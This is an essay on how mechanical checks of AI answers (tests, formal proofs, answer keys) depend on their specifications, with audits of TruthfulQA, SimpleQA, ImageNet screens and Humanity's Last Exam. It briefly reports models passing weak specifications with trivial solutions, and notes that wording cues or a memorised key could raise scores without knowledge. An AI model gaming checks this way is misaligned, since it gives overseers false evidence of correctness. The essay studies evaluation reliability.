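# How mechanical checking of AI answers moves judgment to the author of the specification

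## What a mechanical check decides and what the author of the specification decides

Mechanical checking means marking an AI model's output by fixed rules, without a person reading and judging it. A test runner runs a program a language model wrote and reports whether it passes the tests. A proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language, accepts or rejects a model's proof. A script compares a model's answer to a factual question with the answer on a list. Researchers use such checks to compare and train models, because a computer can run a great many checks in the time a person would take to read one long answer carefully.

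Every such check compares the output with something that somebody supplied beforehand. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and tests only that the output is in increasing order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The test runner applied the rule correctly, but the programmer left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, and running the test again won't reveal the omission.

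*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce its work on faulty specifications, and the example is realistic. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote programs together with proofs that the programs were correct. Inspection showed that where a specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions and the verifier accepted them. Experienced readers can overlook such a weakness. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice, so an empty list would always satisfy it.

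### Specifications and checks

Here, a *specification* is anything that sets in advance what counts as correct. A *mechanical check* compares an output with a specification by fixed rules, without anyone judging the output anew. Three kinds of specification matter for scoring language models: test suites, formal theorem statements and answer keys.

A test suite is a set of inputs with conditions on what a program should do with them. It covers finitely many cases, so a program can pass all of them and fail on the next input. A formal theorem statement expresses a claim in a language precise enough for software to check a proof of it, and a proof covers every case the statement covers. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the *Lean kernel* decides whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026)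 stresses that this leaves open whether the statement matches the problem its author had in mind. An *answer key* is the list of reference answers used to mark responses to a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions for comparing models.

A formal statement is *faithful* if it matches the meaning of the informal problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well models write specifications, counts a specification as faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal problem allows. A specification can fail this criterion by being too weak or too strong. The sorting rule above is too weak, so a verifier may certify a wrong program. A rule that also prohibited repeated numbers in the result would be too strong, because a correct sorting function would fail it on the list 2, 2, 1.

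A model can lose a mark for three reasons, which the final score does not distinguish. A *benchmark error* is a defective question or key. A *grader error* is a correct answer marked wrong, for instance because the key has 1/2, the model wrote 0.5 and the comparison rule treats the two as different. Only a *model error*, a wrong answer to a sound question, is evidence of the model's shortcomings.

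### The argument, premise by premise

The case that mechanical checking moves judgment, and does not remove it, runs as follows.

1. To score how often a model's answers are true, an evaluator needs a standard of truth to set them against.
2. In some domains a machine can check an answer far more cheaply than anyone can produce one.
3. An evaluator in those domains therefore seems to have no need to judge what is true.
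4. But a mechanical check certifies only that an output agrees with a specification.
5. Agreement with a specification is good evidence of truth only if the specification is correct, and somebody judged that it was.
6. Hence the judgment has moved from the output to the specification, and from the person who marks to the person who wrote what the marking relies on.

In dentistry, an AI system's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the standard in the opening premise. Several research groups have built AI systems to detect apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, on X-ray images. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such systems. In 34 of them, the researchers scored the system against a human reading of the same image the system analyzed, or left the source of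 their standard unclear. One commercial platform found 92.3% of lesions when readers of the same images supplied the standard, and 47.9% when the standard came from blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain part of that gap. Still, the 92.3% measures agreement with people looking at the same images, not the share of diseased teeth that the platform finds.

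In his well-known essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei argues that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Wei also lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Other tasks are hard to check until someone has prepared for them. A competition problem in mathematics becomes trivial to mark with an answer key, and code becomes quick to mark once someone has written good test cases. A sudoku is easy to check because of the puzzle's rules, whereas an answer key makes checking easy because someone has already judged which answer is right.

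This difference also limits how much the argument proves. The specification of a sudoku is just its rules, which everybody agrees on, so the fifth premise involves almost no judgment in that case. The argument shows where judgment is made but not how much is needed, and a factual question or a vaguely worded software request may need a great deal.

Almost by definition, a mechanical check certifies only that an answer agrees with its specification. Amster and colleagues collected 362 pairs of an English requirement and a formal contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In 182 of the pairs, the contract did not match the requirement but still passed verification. The source benchmark required this by design, so the figure does not estimate how often such mismatches occur in practice. The pairs do show that passing verification does not by itself show that a contract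 is good. Bursuc and colleagues give a rough idea of frequency. They inspected a sample of their models' successes, drawing five outputs at random for each language and data source, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

A machine can to some extent judge the specification as well, which might seem to undermine the fifth premise. Lahiri describes automatic measures that run a specification against examples of inputs with their right outputs. A sound specification accepts all the right outputs, and a complete one rejects altered versions of them. Such a measure exposed the hole that the expert reviewers had missed in GPT-4's specification for common elements. But the measure works only because the examples are right, and somebody had to judge that. Lahiri concludes that the user remains the only authority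 on whether a specification is correct. The argument therefore still holds, although the judgment moves to the examples, where it is often easier to make (most people can tell whether 2 and 3 are the elements that two short lists share).

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote a large collection of security software with machine-checked proofs, and the bottleneck moved from writing the software to specifying it correctly. Published test data, trials against other software and human review of the specifications caught faults that the proofs had missed.

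Moving judgment to the author of the specification may still gain something, and the claim that it gains nothing would need separate evidence. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues for a gain using the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its statement is short and its proof runs to hundreds of pages, so a person who has to check only the statement has far less to check. Similarly, an answer key has to be written only once and can then be used to grade any number of models. How far the saving extends depends on how hard specifications are to judge, which the argument in premises doesn't address.

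### Independence and five ways to lose it

If every score depends on the author's judgment, it matters how that judgment relates to the model. A specification is *independent* of a model it scores when its errors and choices do not vary with the model's. The definition includes choices because many specifications settle a point on which reasonable people differ, and a model that happens to settle it the same way gains marks without being more correct. The most damaging failure of independence is the *shared error*, an item on which the specification and the model are wrong in the same way, so the check scores the model as correct.

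Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, insists that independence belongs to a pair and never to one member of it. A given verifier may be independent of one programmer and closely tied to another. Ghanem puts this into a formula from the study of software reliability. For each task x, let b(x) be the probability that the builder of a program introduces a certain flaw, and t(x) the probability that the verifier misses the flaw when it is there. If the two fail by separate chance on any given task, the probability that a flaw escapes both, averaged over all tasks, is

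P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average and Cov, the covariance, is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same tasks. Suppose both averages are 10%. If b and t do not vary together, the covariance is zero and 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. If instead the builder always fails on one particular tenth of the tasks and never elsewhere, and the verifier is blind on exactly that tenth, the figure is 10%. Each party is as good as before, taken alone, and ten times as much gets past them.

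An answer key can be independent of every model it grades and still be worthless, as it would be if someone filled it in by tossing coins. Alkhattab and Bokhary likewise distinguish the independence of a medical reference from its accuracy and validity.

An evaluator can lose independence in at least five ways. This working classification does not appear in this form in any of the works named here.

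The clearest case is a model that writes its own specification. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), developers seldom write tests before they prompt a coding tool. The tool writes the tests along with the code, so the tests aren't independent evidence that the code is correct. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, keeping only the numbers that occurred once. If the model chooses the first reading, it will write the function that way and, if asked, a test to match. The test will pass even if the user wanted 1, 3, 4, so it won't reveal the mistake.

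An author who is separate from the model may still make the same errors. The author might be another model trained on much the same text, or a person who picked up a misconception from books and websites that were also in the training data. Ghanem observes that two companies with separate staff, management and finances can meet the usual standards for independent verification while using the same underlying model and so sharing its blind spots. Ghanem acknowledges that how strongly failures correlate between models in different roles is still partly a hypothesis.

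Selection can break independence even when the original author had no connection with any model. A *failure screen* is a rule that keeps a question for a benchmark only if chosen models fail it. It is meant to find hard questions, but even a model that knows the subject well fails a question whose answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of all labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were wrong, against 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group had missed. The dependence here has the opposite sign, because the screen removes questions on which the key and the models make the same error and keeps those on which they disagree. The models used for screening therefore score lower than they should, and models resembling them probably do too.

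One danger in correcting a benchmark is *one-sided repair*, which means correcting a specification only on items where the model was marked wrong. It is a natural way to save effort, since those are the items people complain about. Guo mentions a family of methods that look for label errors in a similar way, by flagging labels that conflict with a model's output. This kind of search is unlikely to find an error that the model and the label share, because their answers match.

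The final problem is *exposure*, which occurs when the specification or the reference solution was in the model's training data. Such a model can give the answer in the key even if it couldn't have worked it out, and it will also reproduce the key's mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues guarded against a related problem during testing by withholding the unit tests (small tests of individual functions) from the models, which could otherwise easily have written programs to fit them.

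### An example with 1,000 questions

To see how these failures affect a score, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them. A model also answers 100 questions wrongly, so its true accuracy is 90%. The check marks an answer correct whenever it matches the key, which happens when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer.

If the errors are independent, the model should also be wrong on about 10 of the 100 questions where the key is wrong. Assume that the two wrong answers differ on those 10. Then the key, the model or both are wrong on 190 questions, and the model earns marks on the other 810, for a score of 81%. Now suppose that half the errors are shared, so that the key and the model give the same wrong answer on 50 questions, while the other 50 errors of each fall on separate questions. Both are right on 850 questions, and the model also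 earns marks for the 50 shared errors, so it scores 90%. If all 100 errors are shared, it scores 100%.

| Errors of key and model | Both right | Same wrong answer | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with different wrong answers | 810 | 0 | 81% | 90% |
| Half shared | 850 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| All shared | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |

The score in the middle row equals the true accuracy only because the 50 marks that the model loses unfairly happen to balance the 50 that it gains unfairly. In general, let k be the share of questions on which the key is wrong, m the share on which the model is wrong, b the share on which both are wrong, and s the share on which both have the same wrong answer. The score is then 1 − k − m + b + s. True accuracy is 1 − m, so the score is too high when b + s is greater than k and too low when b + s is less than k. If the questions allow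 only yes or no, two wrong answers are always the same, and independent errors give a score of 82% instead of 81%.

The same pattern is familiar in fields that have long used imperfect references. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) explains that reference errors usually lower a classifier's measured accuracy when they are independent of the classifier's own errors, but raise it when the two are strongly correlated. Medical measures can behave slightly differently because some count only the patients who test positive on the reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test that detects 80% of true cases, scored against a reference test that detects only half of them. The measured detection rate stays at 80% if the two tests' errors are unrelated, but rises to 96% if the tests have a correlation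 of 0.4 among the sick.

The three rows also show that an evaluator who sees a score of 90% cannot tell from the score alone whether the key is perfect or whether a tenth of it is wrong and the model shares half of those errors. A score above 90% against the flawed key does show that the model has reproduced some of the key's mistakes, because a model that never erred would score exactly 90%. A model that had memorised the key would be in the bottom row.

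The effect of repairs and screens depends on the row. Suppose a reviewer corrects the key only on questions where the model lost the mark. With independent errors and different wrong answers, the 190 questions the reviewer examines include all 100 faulty entries, and the corrected score is exactly right at 90%. With half the errors shared, the reviewer finds 50 faulty entries and misses the other 50, and the score rises from 90%, which was correct by accident, to 95%. In the independent case, a failure screen that kept only the 190 lost questions would produce a benchmark with a wrong key on 100 of them, or 53%, compared with 10% in the original.

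Rankings are least reliable when some models share more of the key's errors than others do. A second model that errs on only 50 questions, independently of the key and with different wrong answers, scores 85.5%. It correctly ranks above the first model if that model's errors are also independent of the key, because the first model then scores 81%. But if the first model shares half its errors with the key, it scores 90% and ranks higher, although its true accuracy is 90% and the second model's is 95%. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar result from simulations of medical tests. An imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were closely correlated with those of the reference and the other's were not.

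## Answer keys for factual questions in TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Researchers use TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions, to measure how often language models give true answers. Most of the questions can't be answered by calculation, so to write the answer keys, someone had to look up facts such as when a town was founded or whether coughing stops a heart attack, and decide which source to believe.

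### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to measure *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that language models learn from human text. For example, if many people write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model is likely to repeat it. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on health, law, conspiracy theories and 35 other categories, choosing questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. They also wrote all the reference answers, both true and false.

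TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world", so a statement that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. The paper compares this strict standard to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, which was also one of its main sources. For each question, the researchers took true answers directly from Wikipedia or another listed page and added variations in wording. To find false answers, they also searched the internet for misconceptions and conspiracy theories about the subject.

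In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, an online post about the benchmark, someone who had worked on the labels acknowledged that TruthfulQA contains mistakes, as almost all similar benchmarks do. A critic of the labelling replied that Wikipedia made up 60% of the sources for true answers. The critic accepted Wikipedia as a source for questions like what happens to an earthworm cut in half, but not for questions about politics, conspiracy theories or facts that change over time.

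Some entries require judgment as well as research. One question is "Are you conscious?" When GPT-J, an early open model, answered that it was, the evaluators marked the answer false. No encyclopedia article establishes which systems are conscious, though few people would defend GPT-J's answer. The same answer from any later model would also be marked false. Another question is about UK law on hitting your children. Under the evaluators' guidelines, the answer that it is illegal is "mostly untrue" and scores 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The law differs between parts of the UK, so scoring an answer about the whole country requires choosing how to treat those differences.

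Lin and colleagues also had to decide how to score refusals. They counted "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, so a model that always gave this answer would be perfectly truthful by their definition. They therefore also scored how informative answers were. The best model they tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

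TruthfulQA also used a model to choose questions. It tested its first drafts on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and dropped those the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. It then added another 380 that its writers expected people and models to get wrong, without testing them on GPT-3.

Two outside researchers checked the TruthfulQA key. One saw 100 randomly chosen questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and had to pick the true one. This researcher's choices differed from the key on 7% of the questions. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and the authors marked 6% of those answers false. The authors attributed both figures partly to haste, because the researchers had spent less than two minutes on each question. After rewording 43 questions, the authors estimated that people who had read the instructions would disagree with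 their evaluations on 2–6% of questions. That estimate leaves out people who would object to the literal standard itself.

TruthfulQA's answer key is independent of popular writing in a way that many answer keys are not. TruthfulQA chose subjects on which popular writing is wrong and wrote the key to contradict it, so a model that repeats popular errors loses marks. This protection is weaker where Wikipedia is mistaken, because TruthfulQA relied on Wikipedia for many of the true answers.

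Researchers still use the benchmark. *TriEval* (2026), a set of low-cost tests for language models, includes 60 of its questions and calls it one of the most reliable benchmarks for factual accuracy. In one example of a grader error from the paper, Anthropic's Claude Haiku was asked what CERN did in 2012 and correctly chose the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the check marked it wrong because it answered in a sentence instead of the single letter the instructions required.

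Many users prefer a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because a computer can mark it by fixed rules, but the answer options can give the answer away. TruthfulQA's creators responded to this criticism with a new version, described in *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Models scored about the same on both versions, so they concluded that past results were probably valid. *DISCO* (2025), which used the new version, reports that it has 791 questions and pairs the best correct answer with the best incorrect one.

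The new pairs still contain clues. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical classifier that uses only features of an answer's wording, such as its length and whether it opens with a negation. Without access to the questions, it picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the signal comes from negation, as one might expect, since true answers written to correct a myth often begin with "No". A model that learned this pattern could raise its score without knowing any of the facts.

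### SimpleQA

By 2024 OpenAI wanted a harder test with answers that were easier to mark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote the questions and answers. Every question had to have a "single, indisputable answer" that would not change and that someone could have found by the end of 2023.

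The trainers had to support each answer with a web page. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. The two trainers' sources also had to include at least two different websites. Wikipedia was the most common source, used for about 3,500 of the questions. Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, was second with 410.

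Models helped check the questions and grade the answers. While writing a question, the trainer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. ChatGPT flagged questions that broke the rules, polished the grammar, and decided whether the two trainers' answers matched. In the finished benchmark, ChatGPT compares each model's answer with the key, so the check isn't strictly mechanical. It still seems to work well, since Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with ChatGPT on two.

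To estimate how many entries were wrong, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. ChatGPT marked 56 of the answers as wrong, and the researchers examined each one. In 15 cases ChatGPT had made a mistake. The third trainer had given an incomplete answer in seven cases and contradicted their own source in six. The remaining 28 came from real problems with the data, so the researchers estimated an error rate of around 3%.

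One of the faulty questions was about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Wikipedia and the History Channel's website gave different dates. Another was about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, but it appeared in both 2014 and 2015. If the key lists only one of two defensible answers, a model that gives the other loses the mark.

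Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the 3% estimate assumes ChatGPT never wrongly accepted an answer from the third trainer. It also assumes that the three trainers never agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers do not describe inspecting the 944 answers that matched the key. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* calls this estimate the dataset's "inherent error rate", but it covers only errors found because the third trainer disagreed.

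### SimpleQA Verified

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions. The team, from Google, objected to wrong answers in the key, an uneven choice of topics and repetition. For example, the original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The researchers did the work themselves and measured how Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each step. The score in the table combines the share of all questions the model got right with the share of attempted questions it got right.

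| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and kinds of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
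| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Resolving the conflicts removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or about 12%. OpenAI had estimated 3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Google's team looked for any clear ambiguity or conflict between sources. Its earlier steps had also favoured questions that three leading models all failed, which tends to concentrate faulty entries. Gemini's score rose by 2.5 percentage points when the team removed the disputed questions, and by another 1.9 when it accepted ranges of numbers. Gemini had apparently lost more marks than it gained from faults in the key and the marking, though disputed questions may also be harder for other reasons.

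The ranges changed what counted as a correct answer. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the key has 2,111,578. A model that answered 2,111,532 was marked wrong under the old rule, but the new key accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. That range is reasonable for testing whether a model roughly knows the figure, but it conflicts with the wording of the question. For the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour, the key has 105 km and accepts 103 to 107. One model answered 103 km, explaining that the organisers had shortened the race because of heat, and is now marked correct. If the model was right about that, the key's central figure is wrong, but the grade doesn't show the conflict.

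To find conflicting sources, Haas and colleagues compared the original reference pages with answers from several models that could search the web. The models' answers therefore played a part in judging the key itself, though the authors did the reviewing. For numerical questions, they also reused SimpleQA's existing answer as the centre of the permitted 5% margin. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in well-known benchmarks reappear in benchmarks derived from them, because the later authors treat the original label as settled.

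Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark itself, partly to supply scores for its index of model capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, models used to lose marks for declining to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that they were playing a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and retired the old scores. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

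A model that always admitted ignorance would therefore get full marks for truthfulness on TruthfulQA and a zero from Epoch. Both rules are reasonable, because the first measures whether a model avoids false statements and the second measures how many facts it can produce. The evaluator has to choose a rule before testing any model, and that choice can affect a score far more than a few wrong entries in the answer key.

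### Whether agreement between annotators makes a key independent

A defender of SimpleQA could argue that its answer key is independent of the models it scores because two people working separately had to reach the same answer. If each makes occasional mistakes, they will rarely make the same one, and any question they disagree on is removed.

Comparing two annotators' answers works well against slips such as a misread date or a typing error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, separates errors that depend on the annotator from errors that depend on the item. An ambiguous claim, for instance, can lead both annotators to the same mistake, which comparing their answers won't reveal.

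A wrong web page can have the same effect. Suppose a benchmark starts with 1,000 questions, and for 20 of them the page everyone consults is wrong. Two annotators look up every answer, and each independently slips on 5% of the questions, never making the same slip as the other. They agree on about 902 questions, including about 18 where both copied the page's error. Keeping only the questions where they agree removes the slips, but 2% of the remaining answers are wrong, the same rate at which the pages were wrong.

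If a third annotator answers the 902 questions from the same pages and gets about 45 wrong, a reviewer who checks the disagreements against those pages will blame the annotator every time and estimate the key's error rate at zero. A model that knows the true answers will lose 18 marks for contradicting errors in the pages, while a model that has learned the pages perfectly will score 100%.

The numbers are invented, but models and benchmarks do share sources. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that developers train language models on Wikipedia and benchmark authors take reference answers from it. With the help of a model that searched for contradictions, they examined 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia and confirmed by hand that 23 of them (3.3%) conflicted with something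 else in the encyclopedia.

For example, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. Two annotators would agree on the wrong year if they both opened that table, and would disagree and discard the question if they opened different pages. Semnani and colleagues also found such contradictions affecting 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a benchmark whose questions are supposed to have unique answers.

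These figures don't measure the rate of shared errors in SimpleQA. When two statements conflict, the one in the key may be correct. But the search would miss any error that Wikipedia repeats consistently, and annotators are especially unlikely to notice such errors. OpenAI's requirement of two websites offers some protection only if the second site didn't copy from the first or from a common source.

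Google's changes may have tied the key more closely to the models' training data. Out of respect for publishers' wishes, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions whose source sites had adopted controls on AI crawlers. The remaining questions therefore rely more on pages that developers are free to collect. The team also reports that models with web search get nearly perfect scores, so the key evidently agrees with what a web search finds. Neither the search nor the trainers' web links can show how often the web is wrong.

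An answer key that shares a source with the model distorts the score only where the source is wrong and the model remembers what it says. Models can't be assumed to remember every page in their training data, since the best one in Google's comparison scored only 55.6%. If 2% of the key's answers come from wrong pages and a model recalls half of those pages, its score rises by one percentage point. That is small compared with most differences between models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5 by only 3.3 points. The advantage grows as models memorise more, so it matters most near the top of the scale. Experiments are needed to find out whether people and models make the same errors, because agreement between annotators can't show this.

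*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer benchmark that requires the common source. In its test of what models remember, Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer, because models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. This is a sensible way to measure recall, but if Wikipedia is wrong, a model that has memorised the error will be marked correct.

Checking a key against different sources can reveal problems that agreement alone does not. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) rechecked all 817 TruthfulQA questions against sources such as official government agencies, because the key lacked many answers that seemed correct. It updated 238 entries, or 29%, although the original validation had suggested disagreement on only 2–6%. Much of the difference may come from facts that had changed since 2021 and from correct answers missing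 from the lists, so the updates do not show that 29% of the original answers were false. The original validation could not have found missing correct answers, because the validator only chose between one listed true answer and one listed false one.

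## Questions kept because models failed them

TruthfulQA and SimpleQA both used models to help choose questions. Other benchmarks go further and keep only questions that every model in a chosen group fails, because a test that every model passes can't show which one is better.

Screening for questions that models fail keeps both hard questions and questions with wrong answer keys. The share with wrong keys grows as models improve. Better models solve more of the sound questions, which the screen then removes, but their knowledge doesn't help them match a wrong key. A perfect model would fail only the questions with wrong keys, so those would be the only ones left in the benchmark.

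A short formula describes the effect. Let π be the share of all candidate questions with a wrong key, c the share of those faulty questions that survive the screen, and f the share of all candidates that survive. The share of survivors with a wrong key is then

θ = πc / f

The formula follows from counting, because πc is the share of candidate questions that are faulty and survive the screen. The screen raises the error rate whenever faulty questions survive more often than the average question. Applying the formula requires knowing which answer keys are wrong, and few benchmarks have had every question carefully checked a second time.

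### Failure screens on ImageNet

ImageNet is an exception. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and two separate teams have had people relabel them. For ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and Guo counts an original label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to that class. For ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. ReImageNet puts the share of wrong original labels at 11.1% and ReaL at 15.7%. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, so even here, whether a label counts as wrong depends somewhat on who judges it.

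Guo tested 103 public image classifiers, 67 of which had been trained on ImageNet's own labels, and used 66 of those 67 to build several hundred screens of varying strictness. One mild screen kept only the images that a single ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong. It kept about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. The share with wrong labels rose as screens required more classifiers to fail. All 66 classifiers failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of these had wrong labels by ReImageNet's standard, or 69% by ReaL's.

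The study's counts show where the 61% comes from. Leaving out images that the annotators were unsure about, ImageNet has 5,410 wrong labels and 43,502 correct ones. About 1,120 of the mislabelled images survived the strictest screen, or 21%, compared with about 710 of the correctly labelled ones, or 1.6%. Overall, 3.75% of images survived, so

θ = 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375 ≈ 0.61

The screen removed 79% of the mislabelled images because at least one classifier had made the same error as the label. It removed an even larger share of the correctly labelled images, so the error rate among the remaining images rose.

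A benchmark builder would be looking for correctly labelled photographs of a single object that no classifier recognised, but only 11% of the images kept fit that description. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name an object that was in the photograph and still be marked wrong.

Guo also ranked the images by the average probability the classifiers gave the original label, and took the lowest-ranked ones, matching the number that had survived the strictest screen. Of these, 58% had wrong labels. Researchers use similar rankings to find labels that need correcting, but a builder who keeps images because models failed them selects much the same images and publishes them as hard questions.

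### Predicting the errors a screen lets through

If the error rate depends mainly on how many images survive, a builder could estimate it without relabelling anything. Guo fitted the curve c = Af^β, where A and β are constants. Substituting this into the formula gives an error rate of θ = πAf^(β−1). With the fitted β of about 0.53, the error rate rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of surviving images halves. For the main predictions, Guo fitted the constants separately for each way of making a screen stricter, such as adding models or showing one model more views of the image.

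The curve predicted error rates well for new classifiers on the same images. Guo had left two groups out of the fit, 22 models trained on image-text pairs and 14 pretrained on very large image collections. For both, the predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Guo then applied the selection rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images, and ran the 66-classifier screen on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images collected in the same way.

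| Screen | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on 324 crops of the image | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one model, limited to 200 classes, fails on ten crops | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2: all 66 classifiers fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The prediction was furthest off for ImageNet-A's rule because the rule limited the classifier to 200 classes. When the classifier could choose from all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images survived and 28% of those had wrong labels, within 4 points of the prediction. Limiting the choice to 200 classes cut the survivors to 2.3% of the images but hardly changed the share with wrong labels, apparently because it prevented confusions about as often for correctly labelled images as for mislabelled ones. On the curve, fewer survivors mean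 a stricter screen and a larger share of wrong labels, so the prediction was far too high.

The replay does not measure the quality of the published ImageNet-A, because people selected clear images for it after the screen. One annotator checked a sample of 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer. Of the 140 labels the annotator could judge, 10% were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The other 60 images were marked unclear, so the share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

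The curve erred in the other direction on ImageNet-V2 and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes where only 0.8% of labels are wrong. One of the strictest CIFAR-10 screens left 13 images, and 7 of them had wrong labels. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled image, so the screen is close to the case of the perfect model. Starting with a clean set therefore offers limited protection when the screening models are very good.

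### How the errors change scores

Wrong labels usually lower scores on a screened benchmark, but the size of the measured effect depends on how one corrects them. ImageNet-Hard took about half of its images from ImageNet, and Guo found that for 32% of those with a clear verdict, none of the answers the benchmark accepted was correct. When Guo added the right answers and left the wrong ones in place, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.

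Guo then accepted only classes that appeared in the image, and left out images that contained none of ImageNet's classes. On the remaining images, the same model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained marks on 26% of its original errors but lost them on 13% of its original successes, where it had matched a wrong label. ImageNet-Hard screened with a single model, CLIP, which removes only the errors that CLIP shares with the labels. Other models can still earn marks for their own errors that match the labels. Adding right answers without removing wrong ones leaves those marks in place, much as one-sided repair does.

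Rankings changed less than accuracy. Under the stricter correction, the ten best models moved by at most two places.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known text benchmark built with a failure screen, a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI assembled it by offering prizes for questions and testing each one on leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if all the models failed it. Multiple-choice questions had a different rule, because a model can get them right by guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who worked in two rounds. One question may have taken several attempts, so the share of questions that passed the screen can't be calculated from these figures.

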